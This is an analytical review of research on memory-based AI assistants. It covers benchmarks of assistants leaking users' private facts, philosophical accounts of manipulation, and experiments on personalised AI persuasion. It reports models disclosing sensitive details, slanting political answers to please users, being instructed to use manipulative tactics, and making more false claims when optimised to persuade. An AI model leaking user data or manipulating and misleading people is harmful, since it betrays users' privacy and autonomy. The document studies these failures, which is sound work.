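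The researchers had GPT-5 decide which facts belonged in which message while playing three kinds of people from Westin's surveys: one who guards privacy closely, one who weighs it against other things, and one who hardly cares. A fact counted as necessary or inappropriate only if all three agreed. This limits the test to fairly clear cases, but no human checked whether real people would agree. The models' mistakes included telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and telling an emergency room about a withheld $3,500 bonus.

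The benchmark has two measures. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that a message includes, averaged over tasks. Violation is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once when it should have withheld them, across five attempts at each task.

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
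| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues stress the trade-off between avoiding privacy violations and writing complete messages. GPT-4o fits that description, with the fewest violations and the least complete messages, but the other models fit it less well. GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B included almost the same share of the necessary facts, but Qwen revealed nearly three times as many of the inappropriate ones. Claude Sonnet 4 beat Qwen on both measures. Only GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 lie on the frontier. Across all eight models, the correlation between violation and completeness is only about 0.35, which chance could easily produce with so few models.

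Better evidence for a trade-off comes from varying the instructions to one model. Telling GPT-5 to include only what was necessary, or the absolute minimum, reduced both violations and completeness. Stressing that it should get the task done increased both. The instructions seem to have changed how much GPT-5 wrote more than how well it chose what to include.

GPT-5 usually picked the right subject but not always the right details within it. When it wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but over the five attempts it also revealed 14% of those the office did not need. A rule such as "never mention money" can't easily prevent this kind of mistake, because the letter is about money.

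### How a small chance adds up

A violation score of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked a given fact. The score counts a fact if it leaked even once, and each fact had many chances to do so. The probability that something happens at least once in *n* independent tries, if it has a probability *p* each time, is:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant has a 2% chance of revealing a fact in each task, the chance that it does so at least once in 40 tasks is:

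1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

So the user would have slightly less than a 50% chance of keeping the fact private. The chance of disclosure is 18% after 10 tasks and 87% after 100. Someone who lets an assistant answer several emails a day would reach 100 tasks within weeks.

The calculation assumes that every task carries the same risk and that the results are independent. At the other extreme, one fact in fifty might leak in every task and the rest might never leak. The average risk per task would again be 2%, but the share of facts leaked after 40 tasks would still be 2%.

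GPT-5's results fall between these extremes. With one attempt at each task, the share of facts it had wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. If every task had carried the same 0.1% risk, the formula would give only about 4%, so some later tasks were probably much riskier than the first. With five attempts at each task, the share reached 25.1%. Five independent attempts would have brought it to about 40%, which suggests that GPT-5 partly repeated its mistakes. The five-attempt figure overstates the exposure for a user who reads five drafts and sends one, because only the facts in that draft are revealed to others. It is more relevant to an agent that sends messages by itself.

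Risk also grows with the size of the memory. In an experiment with five of the invented people, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts fixed and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same.

*HEAMS* (2026) compared memory systems on 729 tasks. Putting all the remembered information in the prompt made the assistant far more helpful, but slightly less likely to give a helpful answer that the user could safely send. The share of helpful answers rose from 34% with no memory to 95%, while the share that were both helpful and free of leaks fell from 33% to 29%. The best system recalled memories only when the task needed them, and 46% of its answers were both helpful and free of leaks.

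### Size, reasoning and task success

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested versions of Qwen-3 with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. As size increased, the models at first included more of the necessary facts and revealed fewer unnecessary ones, but both gains levelled off. These results cover only one family of fairly small models from 2025, so a newer generation with better training might not hit the same limit. GPT-5 had already done much better than the largest Qwen-3 model in the test.

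In that study, the version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model that reasons step by step had fewer violations than the ordinary version, with almost no change in completeness. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite in conversations between pairs of agents, where the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B leaked more than the ordinary one (2.2% against 1.8%). But it also shared more of what the task needed (33% against 28%), so it may simply have shared more information overall.

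A company that chooses a model by its task success rate alone can't tell how well the model protects privacy. Guo and colleagues tested agents on office work, and those running Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 often completed about as many tasks as those running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6, but leaked information much more often.

### Leaks that never state the fact

The judge in CIMemories counted only direct leakage, where the message states a fact outright and in full. A message can also cause inferential leakage, where the recipient can work out a private fact from cues in it.

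*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) measured both direct and inferential leakage. It gave assistants memories of invented people, including records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistants then replied to routine requests about hotels, travel, meals and meetings. A reply counted as direct leakage if it contained the attribute's name or a close equivalent from a list. To test for inferential leakage, another model read only the reply and was allowed up to three guesses about the sender. The inferential leakage score was the rate of correct guesses minus the rate for replies written without the sensitive records, which corrects for lucky guesses.

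They tested each assistant with an ordinary instruction to personalise, and again with an added instruction not to overshare sensitive information. The arrows in the table run from the result with the ordinary prompt to the result with the privacy prompt. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies reveals the attribute.

| Model | Direct leakage | Inferential leakage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
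| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% | 90.9% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% | 97.5% → 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% |

With the privacy prompt, the first three models almost never named the attribute, but the guesser could still identify it in 16% to 25% of cases. A test that checked only whether the models named the attribute would have given them a nearly perfect score.

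In one case, a coordinator invites a woman to a conference and asks whether the hotel should know about any special requirements. Her assistant's memory includes medical records that mention type 1 diabetes. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for vegetarian breakfasts, a late checkout and a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin. The reply never named her condition, but the guesser's first guess was diabetes. When the researchers removed the medical records from the memory, the guesser found only that she was vegetarian.

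These disclosures result from world knowledge. The model can use its knowledge that people with type 1 diabetes travel with insulin, which has to stay cool, to be a thoughtful travel assistant. The coordinator knows this too, and can infer the illness from a request for a refrigerator. In Bayesian terms, the request alone has a low likelihood ratio, because plenty of guests want somewhere to keep milk, while a mention of insulin has a very high one. Several weak cues together can reveal as much as one strong cue. The replies that gave away a pregnancy included requests for fully cooked food, drinks without alcohol, an aisle seat or easy access to a toilet, and a colleague who saw all four in one email would very likely infer the pregnancy.

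Deleting the name of the condition from the assistant's memory doesn't solve the problem, because the model can infer the condition from what remains. When the researchers removed words such as "diabetes" from the records but left details such as a list of glucose-monitoring supplies, GPT-6.1 Sol's inferential leakage under the privacy prompt was 25.3%, almost the same as before. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high also did little to reduce inferential leakage, which fell from 45.8% to 39.8% under the ordinary prompt and from 29.4% to 28.6% under the privacy prompt. Direct leakage under the ordinary prompt fell much more, from 18.1% to 4.9%.

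The line between the two kinds of leakage is somewhat artificial. Most people would say that a request for insulin storage reveals the diabetes to the coordinator, but the benchmark counted it as inferential because "insulin" was not on the list. The figures for the same three models are lower, between 13% and 21%, if the guesser gets only one guess. The guesser also had instructions to look for private attributes, while a busy hotel coordinator might not think further about the request.

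Task completion barely changed under the privacy prompt, but this may understate the loss of helpfulness, because the measure covered only requirements that the user's records stated explicitly, such as a meeting that clashed with the checkout time. No record said that the woman needed a refrigerator, so a reply that left it out would have counted as complete, even though she would have arrived with nowhere to keep her insulin. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator without giving the reason, or checking with the user before sending the request. Either approach would protect her privacy without making the trip harder, but a reply that overlooked her need would get the same completion score.

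### Leaks from combinations and patterns

An assistant can also reveal a fact that the user never told it. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) spread the pieces of a sensitive fact over several conversations. In one of their 288 invented cases, one conversation contains the meaning of a code name, which refers to a schedule for repaying overdue rent at a neighbourhood centre. Others connect the code name to the user and give the date of the next payment. An assistant can tell that the user is behind on the rent only by combining these conversations.

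The researchers then gave the assistant an ordinary task that did not require the fact. With six memory systems and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the assistant stated the whole fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the system. It did so in 22.9% of cases when the model received the original conversations in full. Replacing the names and labels that linked the records cut disclosure by about half or more, even when the service, place and date all remained visible. Checking each memory as the system saves it would miss this risk, because each one looks harmless on its own.

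The models in that study were all small (3 to 31 billion parameters) and failed most of the tasks. A stronger model would be better at combining separate pieces of information, but it might also be better at recognizing that the result didn't belong in the message. Google's larger Gemma model disclosed less and completed more tasks than the smaller one.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible kind of leak. A model's output depends on everything in its prompt, so a private fact can slightly change the length, format or wording of a reply on an unrelated subject. A person reading the reply would not notice, but someone who has studied many outputs from the same model can sometimes work out what was in the prompt, including whether a user's memories mention a health condition or a financial event. One reason is that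 a model told to protect a particular number tends to avoid writing it anywhere, and its absence reveals the number.

Fairoze and colleagues found that more capable models leaked more in this way. They attribute this to better instruction-following, because a model that follows a secrecy instruction more closely also changes its behaviour more. Not all of the eight commercial models they tested fit this pattern, and the method requires an attacker with technical skill and access to the same model. The risk is small for someone emailing a hotel, but the finding complicates the argument that better models will protect privacy by following privacy instructions more reliably, since here the instruction itself contributes to the leak.

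### What the benchmarks can and can't tell each other

GPT-5 scored 25.1% for violations in CIMemories, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 25.2% for inferential leakage in InferPriv. These scores measure very different things, so their similarity doesn't show that models made no progress in a year.

| Study | Who learns the fact | What counts against the model | Chances to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Third party | The message states a fact in full | Five attempts at every task where the fact doesn't belong |
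| Huang and colleagues | Third party | Another model guesses the attribute | Five replies to one request |
| Zhang and colleagues | The user | A judge expects the user to feel uncomfortable | One answer, scored from 1 to 5 |
| Monteiro and colleagues | The provider or the user | The person reports discomfort | One rating for each inference |

GPT-5's 25% figure covers a whole set of tasks, so it could result from a low risk in each message. On average, a fact was off limits in about 26 of the 46 tasks. With five attempts at each task, that makes about 130 messages, so a steady risk of around 0.2% per message would be enough. GPT-6.1 Sol had only five replies in which to reveal an attribute, but the recipient could use any hint. GPT-5's figure would have been higher, by an unknown amount, if CIMemories had counted hints.

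Comparisons within a benchmark are much safer because every model is tested with the same judge, people and tasks. They can show, for example, that GPT-5 chose facts better than Qwen-3 32B, or that the privacy prompt reduced both kinds of leakage in all five of the newer models. The direction of a result can also be compared across benchmarks, with some care. Stricter instructions reduced leakage in both CIMemories and InferPriv, but they made GPT-5's messages less complete in CIMemories and hardly affected completion in InferPriv. Newer models may still face this trade-off, because CIMemories required messages to state particular facts, while InferPriv required only that the arrangements suit the user.

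The benchmarks for third parties are also limited because their users are invented. Researchers can't ask the woman with diabetes whether she would rather have the refrigerator or keep her condition from a colleague. Monteiro and colleagues asked real people about real inferences, but only about hypothetical uses of them. A test could combine the two approaches by having people read messages that an assistant had drafted from their own histories and mark what they would have left out.

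None of the three automated tests would flag a violation when the pregnant woman's assistant quietly changes its recommendations, because the assistant writes to nobody and tells her nothing. The closest evidence is the preference narrowing that Wang and colleagues found, but they treated it as a fault in the answers and did not ask whether people who learned about it would also consider it a privacy violation.

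## What separates manipulation from helpful influence

An assistant that changes its recommendations without telling the user may be manipulating her as well as invading her privacy. But every useful answer influences someone, so influence alone can't be wrong. Manipulation is the kind of persuasion that people object to, and philosophers disagree about what makes it objectionable.

Suppose four assistants use the same user model, which records that a woman likes football, acts on messages that arrive after dinner, buys on impulse and votes for left-wing parties.

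- A tutor teaches her probability with penalty kicks.
- A health assistant reminds her to take her blood-pressure tablets after dinner, when she is most receptive.
- A shopping assistant stresses that a coat is selling fast, because she is impulsive.
- A general assistant, asked about rent control, plays down the evidence that it can reduce the number of homes to let. Nobody intended this. The system learned in training that people prefer answers they agree with.

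Most people would accept the tutor and object to the shopping assistant. The reminder and the political answer are harder to judge.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is anything that makes a decision easy to steer, such as fear, tiredness or a habit of following the crowd. Hiddenness is essential to this account because people who don't know about an influence can't weigh it as they would any other consideration, and may act on someone else's reasons while believing they are their own.

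An influence can be open even if nobody explains the psychology behind it. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet can tell roughly who wanted it there and why. The influence would be hidden if a drinks company had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers.

The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people often manipulate each other openly, as with guilt trips and nagging. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of a marketing expert who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but the adverts still make her doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk adds that, under this definition, a salesman stops being a manipulator whenever a customer sees through him. A government that accepted the definition might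 teach the public to spot sales tricks instead of regulating the salesmen who use them.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that an open influence is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or resistible, and then the person has knowingly acted on a bad reason. They can also judge practices instead of results, so that a sales technique is manipulative if a reasonable person would expect it to manipulate customers, even if one of them notices. This handles the salesman case well, but the reply about open influence is less convincing, because a parent's blatant guilt trip seems worse than offering a bad reason and milder than coercion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails in cases like this.

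### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The hidden-influence view is one version of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) explains why this idea is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, it is too narrow, because it covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it but not guilt trips, which give the victim something to reason about. If it means any influence other than rational argument, it is too broad, because it also covers graphic road-safety films and wearing a smart jacket to an interview.

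Some philosophers reply that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that a manipulator turns someone's ability to respond to reasons against them. The shopper reasons about the coat, but she gives too much weight to the chance that it will sell out. Noggle still worries that "reasons" could mean what is good for her, what she believes is good for her, or what is morally right, and these can conflict.

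Trickery accounts define manipulation more specifically, as trying to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters to the choice. So an assistant can trick a user without saying anything false, for example by fixing her attention on the fact that only two coats are left, which doesn't tell her whether she needs one.

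Nagging is a problem for trickery accounts, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times isn't tricking anyone. It is covered by pressure accounts, on which a manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that it becomes coercion. But pressure accounts leave out deception, so some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That definition doesn't explain what the two have in common. In 2025, Noggle proposed that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. This fits a parent who buys the phone while believing it is wrong, but it fits less well if the parent calmly decides that a quiet house is worth buying the phone for.

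Trickery accounts also differ over whether the manipulator must regard the mental state as faulty, as a fraudster does when telling a lie. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that trickery accounts work well when people use AI to commit fraud, but poorly when the system itself influences someone and nobody planned it. Some versions require only that the mental state actually be faulty, so the answer about rent control can be manipulative even if neither the company nor the model has an opinion on the policy.

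### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is concerned with systems that manipulate people even though their designers never meant them to. It describes four properties that a definition of manipulation could draw on, but does not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a chain of causes. For a shopping assistant trained to increase sales, it might be:

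message → feeling of urgency → purchase → reward

The message affects the reward by changing the shopper's feelings, so the system has an incentive to change them. It may never act on this incentive, for example because it had too little training to learn that urgency increases the reward.

A system has intent, in their sense, if it behaves as though it were planning how its actions will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Harm means she ends up worse off than she would have been without the system's action.

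Each property causes difficulties. To measure harm, researchers must decide what to compare the user with. If they compare her with how she was before she used the assistant, every good lesson counts as a harmful change. If they compare her with how she would have been without it, they have to estimate how her political views, for example, would have developed, and people will disagree about which changes are for the worse. A definition without intent would include accidents, such as a harmful message that a system sent once while trying messages at random. A definition that required intent but not harm would include software that orders maths exercises to help students learn.

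The Cardiff University blog post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* objects to "laundry list" accounts in general, because they don't explain what the items have in common and are hard to turn into advice for designers or lawmakers. For example, it isn't clear whether a system with three of the four properties is manipulating anyone. Carroll and colleagues could reply that engineers can remove an incentive or make an influence more visible without settling this question, and that either step should reduce the risk on most definitions. But this would not help a judge who had to decide whether a company had broken a ban on manipulation.

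### How the definitions apply to the four cases

The trickery column uses the version that requires only a mental state that really is faulty.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | The four properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football examples | No, she can see what they are for | No | Incentive and perhaps intent, but no harm |
| Timed reminder | Only if she can't tell that the timing is deliberate | No, the tablets deserve her attention | Incentive, perhaps covertness, probably no harm |
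| Urgent sales message | Yes, unless she realises why she is seeing it | Yes, it exaggerates what matters | Probably all four |
| Slanted political answer | No, because nobody meant to hide anything | Yes, it leaves a false impression | Incentive and covertness; intent and harm are unclear |

The definitions mostly agree about the tutor and the shopping assistant, but the judgement about the reminder depends more on details. If the woman asked for help remembering her tablets and the app told her it would learn the best time, the timing serves a goal she chose and is not hidden. The same technique would be much worse if the app waited until she was too tired to argue and then offered her an expensive supplement.

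Klenk's own definition gives a different result for the reminder. He argues that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reason for doing it. The penalty kicks help the pupil see why the probability is what it is. A well-timed "Take your tablets" shows the patient no reason, so it could count as manipulation if the assistant chose it only because it works. This makes the definition look too broad. Klenk replies that manipulation in his sense is not always wrong, and suspects that it is often permissible when parents do it to young children. But then a separate theory has to explain which manipulation is wrong, which is most of what people wanted the definition to explain.

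The definitions disagree most about the political answer. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intended it to be hidden, so they would not count this case. But the woman still comes away with a false impression of the evidence and can't easily find out that it is false. A definition that excludes this case leaves out one of the likelier ways for an assistant to mislead people.

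### What the user model adds

The tutor shows that personalisation isn't sufficient for manipulation, and it isn't necessary either. A website can show every visitor the same fake countdown, or make a subscription easy to start and very hard to cancel, without knowing anything about them.

An assistant with a user model knows which weaknesses a person has. A shop that knows nothing about its customers has to pressure them all to buy quickly, which will annoy the careful ones. With a user model, it can pressure the impulsive customers and offer anxious ones an extended warranty. Experiments are needed to determine how much this adds to an assistant's persuasive power.

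Personalisation also makes the influence harder to notice, since other people may never see the same message. The legal scholar Willis, as described by Carroll and colleagues, argues that it is hard to prove a personalised advert is manipulative. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would understand an advert, but that test doesn't work well for a message aimed at one person at a particular time of day. The company may also produce too many versions to monitor them all, or to recover a particular one when someone complains.

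The person who receives the message has even less evidence to judge it by. The woman who asked about rent control would need to see what a right-wing user received before she could tell that her own answer was slanted. She would also need a reason to compare the two, and few people expect the facts in an answer to change with how they vote, even though they expect a shop to push its products.

### Whether an AI system needs intent

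Even among people, manipulation may not require a conscious plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia article discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem designed to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, then manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention to manipulate.

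Dropping intent altogether makes the definition of manipulation too broad. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post by philosophers who want to develop an intention-free view, gives a counterexample to the simplest version of that view. Another person triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive an old relationship. That person has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but hasn't manipulated him. Without some further condition, anyone who accidentally stirred up a memory could count as a manipulator.

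Function is one candidate for that condition. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* argues that an influence can be unintentional without being accidental. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, which explains why the cancellation page looks as it does. Setting off Daniel's desire had no such function. If training favoured slanted political answers because raters liked them, pleasing users explains the slant, even though no one chose it. Function seems the best way to count the political answer as manipulation without also counting accidents, though applying it requires evidence about how the system came to behave as it does. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulative Machines*, also tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of machines.

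Whether a system manipulates someone is a separate question from who is to blame. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could attribute intent to a system based on the aims of its designers, its users or the product itself. The court could also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in a negligence case. A company that rewards a model for pleasing people could reasonably foresee some flattery, even if it never wanted any. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other.

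Carroll and colleagues also discuss one way to test for the kind of intent they describe, which is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. Suppose the shopping assistant learns that this customer ignores urgency but responds to flattery. If it starts praising her taste, it is behaving as though it were pursuing the sale. If it keeps repeating that the coat is selling fast, it may only be imitating adverts from its training data. A customer who bought a coat she didn't need is equally badly off in both cases.

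### What a behavioural test would measure

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their minds or behaviour. Neither measurement required them to decide whether the model has intentions.

The study involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one side. Others read cards that also favoured one side. One version of the model's instructions required manipulative tactics. The other gave only the goal and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation.

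For the policy conversations, a language model checked each reply for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for such tactics, and in 8.8% when they gave only the hidden goal.

The researchers asked participants to rate their views from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They also gave them a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. On policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did, but instructing it to use manipulative tactics made no significant difference. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups. These are correlations, and the model may, for instance, have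 appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Neither measure is enough by itself. Counting tactics doesn't show whether they worked, and people can change their minds without being manipulated, as they do with a good tutor. The researchers therefore call their second measure "persuasive efficacy". The list of tactics would probably cover a false claim that the coat was selling fast, but it could easily miss the political answer, which contains no threats, guilt or false promises.

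Comparing the answers from two accounts that differ only in the user's politics would reveal that slant. For the reminder, where the facts stay the same, researchers could tell people how the assistant had adapted its behaviour and see whether this changed what they did. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly uses shifts in belief to test whether an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation can weaken its effect. If an influence disappears once people know about it, it probably depended on being hidden. An influence that survives isn't necessarily harmless, because Klenk's marketing expert knew all about the adverts and they still affected her.

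Researchers could therefore also ask users whether they accept the influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to affect them, for example how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. They also suggest asking afterwards whether people approve of the change. The woman with the tablets would probably approve both times. Approval given only afterwards is weaker evidence, because the system may have changed what users approve of along with what they believe.

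## Whether knowing a person makes AI more persuasive

The pessimistic argument assumes that the more an assistant knows about a person, the more it can influence them. This depends on how much people differ in what persuades them. Knowing that a customer has just had twins helps a car salesman choose which car to show them, but knowing the customer adds little if the same argument works on nearly everybody.

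To test the assumption, researchers have to try the same AI system with and without the personal information:

gain from personalisation = effect with personal information − effect without it

Each effect is a change in opinion or behaviour relative to people whom nobody tried to persuade. If a model moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale when it knows about them and by 9 when it doesn't, it is quite persuasive, but only one of the 10 points comes from the user model. Some experiments personalise the messages for everyone, so they can't separate the effect of the user model from the model's general persuasiveness. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a series of political chatbot studies, of which only the fourth included a group that received generic answers.

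### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same arguments. Suppose a campaign for a new tram line can talk about clean air or about cheap fares. Half the public moves 10 points on hearing about clean air and 6 on hearing about fares, and the other half does the reverse. If the campaign uses one argument for everyone, the average effect is 8 points. If it gives each person the argument that suits them, the effect is 10. In general:

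gain from perfect tailoring = average effect of each person's best argument − average effect of the best single argument

If clean air were the better argument for everyone, the gain would be zero, however much the campaign knew about each voter.

Wrong guesses reduce the gain from tailoring. A campaign that picked the right argument 80% of the time would get 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 points. At 50% it would get 8, the same as with no tailoring, and below that it would do worse. People may also dislike a message that was obviously meant for someone else. In two studies of charity appeals reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones both times. Correctly tailored messages raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies.

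A model that infers traits more accurately should therefore persuade better, up to a limit set by how much people differ. A more capable model might also raise that limit by finding arguments that work on one person but hardly anyone else.

### Early experiments with single messages

In 2024, two groups of researchers tested tailored messages and got opposite results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages matched to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits. Across seven sub-studies with a total of 1,788 people, the matched messages were significantly more influential than messages without personalisation. The researchers measured outcomes such as how persuasive people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate.

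Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, put participants' demographic details into GPT-4's prompt and had it write political messages for each of them in real time. The messages changed people's views, but not significantly more or less than GPT-4's untargeted messages did. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), a later response to two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT study, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that this result did not show that personalisation is useless. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and expected that better models or methods might show an advantage.

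Later studies have had mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that microtargeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political adverts matched to people's personalities were more persuasive. This advantage persisted when a pop-up warned people about the targeting, so it evidently didn't depend on hiding it.

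### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

An assistant can answer a person's objections, which a single message does not allow. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person defended a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

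The study measured the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side afterwards. Compared with human opponents who knew nothing about the participant, GPT-4 with the six facts raised these odds by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the facts raised them by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents who had the facts did slightly worse than those who didn't, but this difference was not significant either.

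The 81.2% figure is easy to misread as the value of the personal information. It compares a machine that knows something about the participant with a person who doesn't, so it includes whatever advantage GPT-4 has over people in general. Dividing one set of odds by the other gives a better estimate:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

On this estimate, the six facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. That is still a large gain, but the evidence for it is statistically weak (p = 0.04) and comes from only 150 debates with the facts and 150 without. Small samples often exaggerate the effects they detect. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, even the comparison with human opponents was not significant.

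It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the facts. Salvi and colleagues compared features of its writing, such as analytical language and emotional tone, and found little difference between the debates with personal information and those without. GPT-4 may have used different arguments but presented them in the same style.

### What moved opinions in the largest study

The largest experiment suggests a much smaller gain. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked to one model, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.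 In follow-ups a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers varied several factors at once, so their results show how much each one contributes. The table gives the gain in points from each change and, for comparison, the effect without it.

| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in place of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
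| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the persuasive effect without it. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: putting the person's opinion and reasons in the prompt, training models on conversations that included such details, and training a second model to choose replies to suit the person. The last two methods also used nine other details, including age, ideology and trust in AI. No method in any of the studies added more than one point.

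The effect of model size is harder to interpret. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. Among models trained for conversation by their own developers, the increase was 0.3 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, so its later training added more than a tenfold increase in scale would be expected to. When the researchers had a second model pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the effect of a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of the older GPT-4o.

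Most of the changes that made the model more persuasive also led it to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect that the experimental conditions could explain, and for 75% among the developers' own models. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 with other instructions.

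Those claims were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one of the studies, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a Llama model to make up information increased its inaccurate claims but not its persuasiveness. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes probably runs out of good ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective conditions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate.

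### Why the results differ

| Study | What the AI knew | Format | Gain over the same AI without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | One message | Significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics | One message | None detected |
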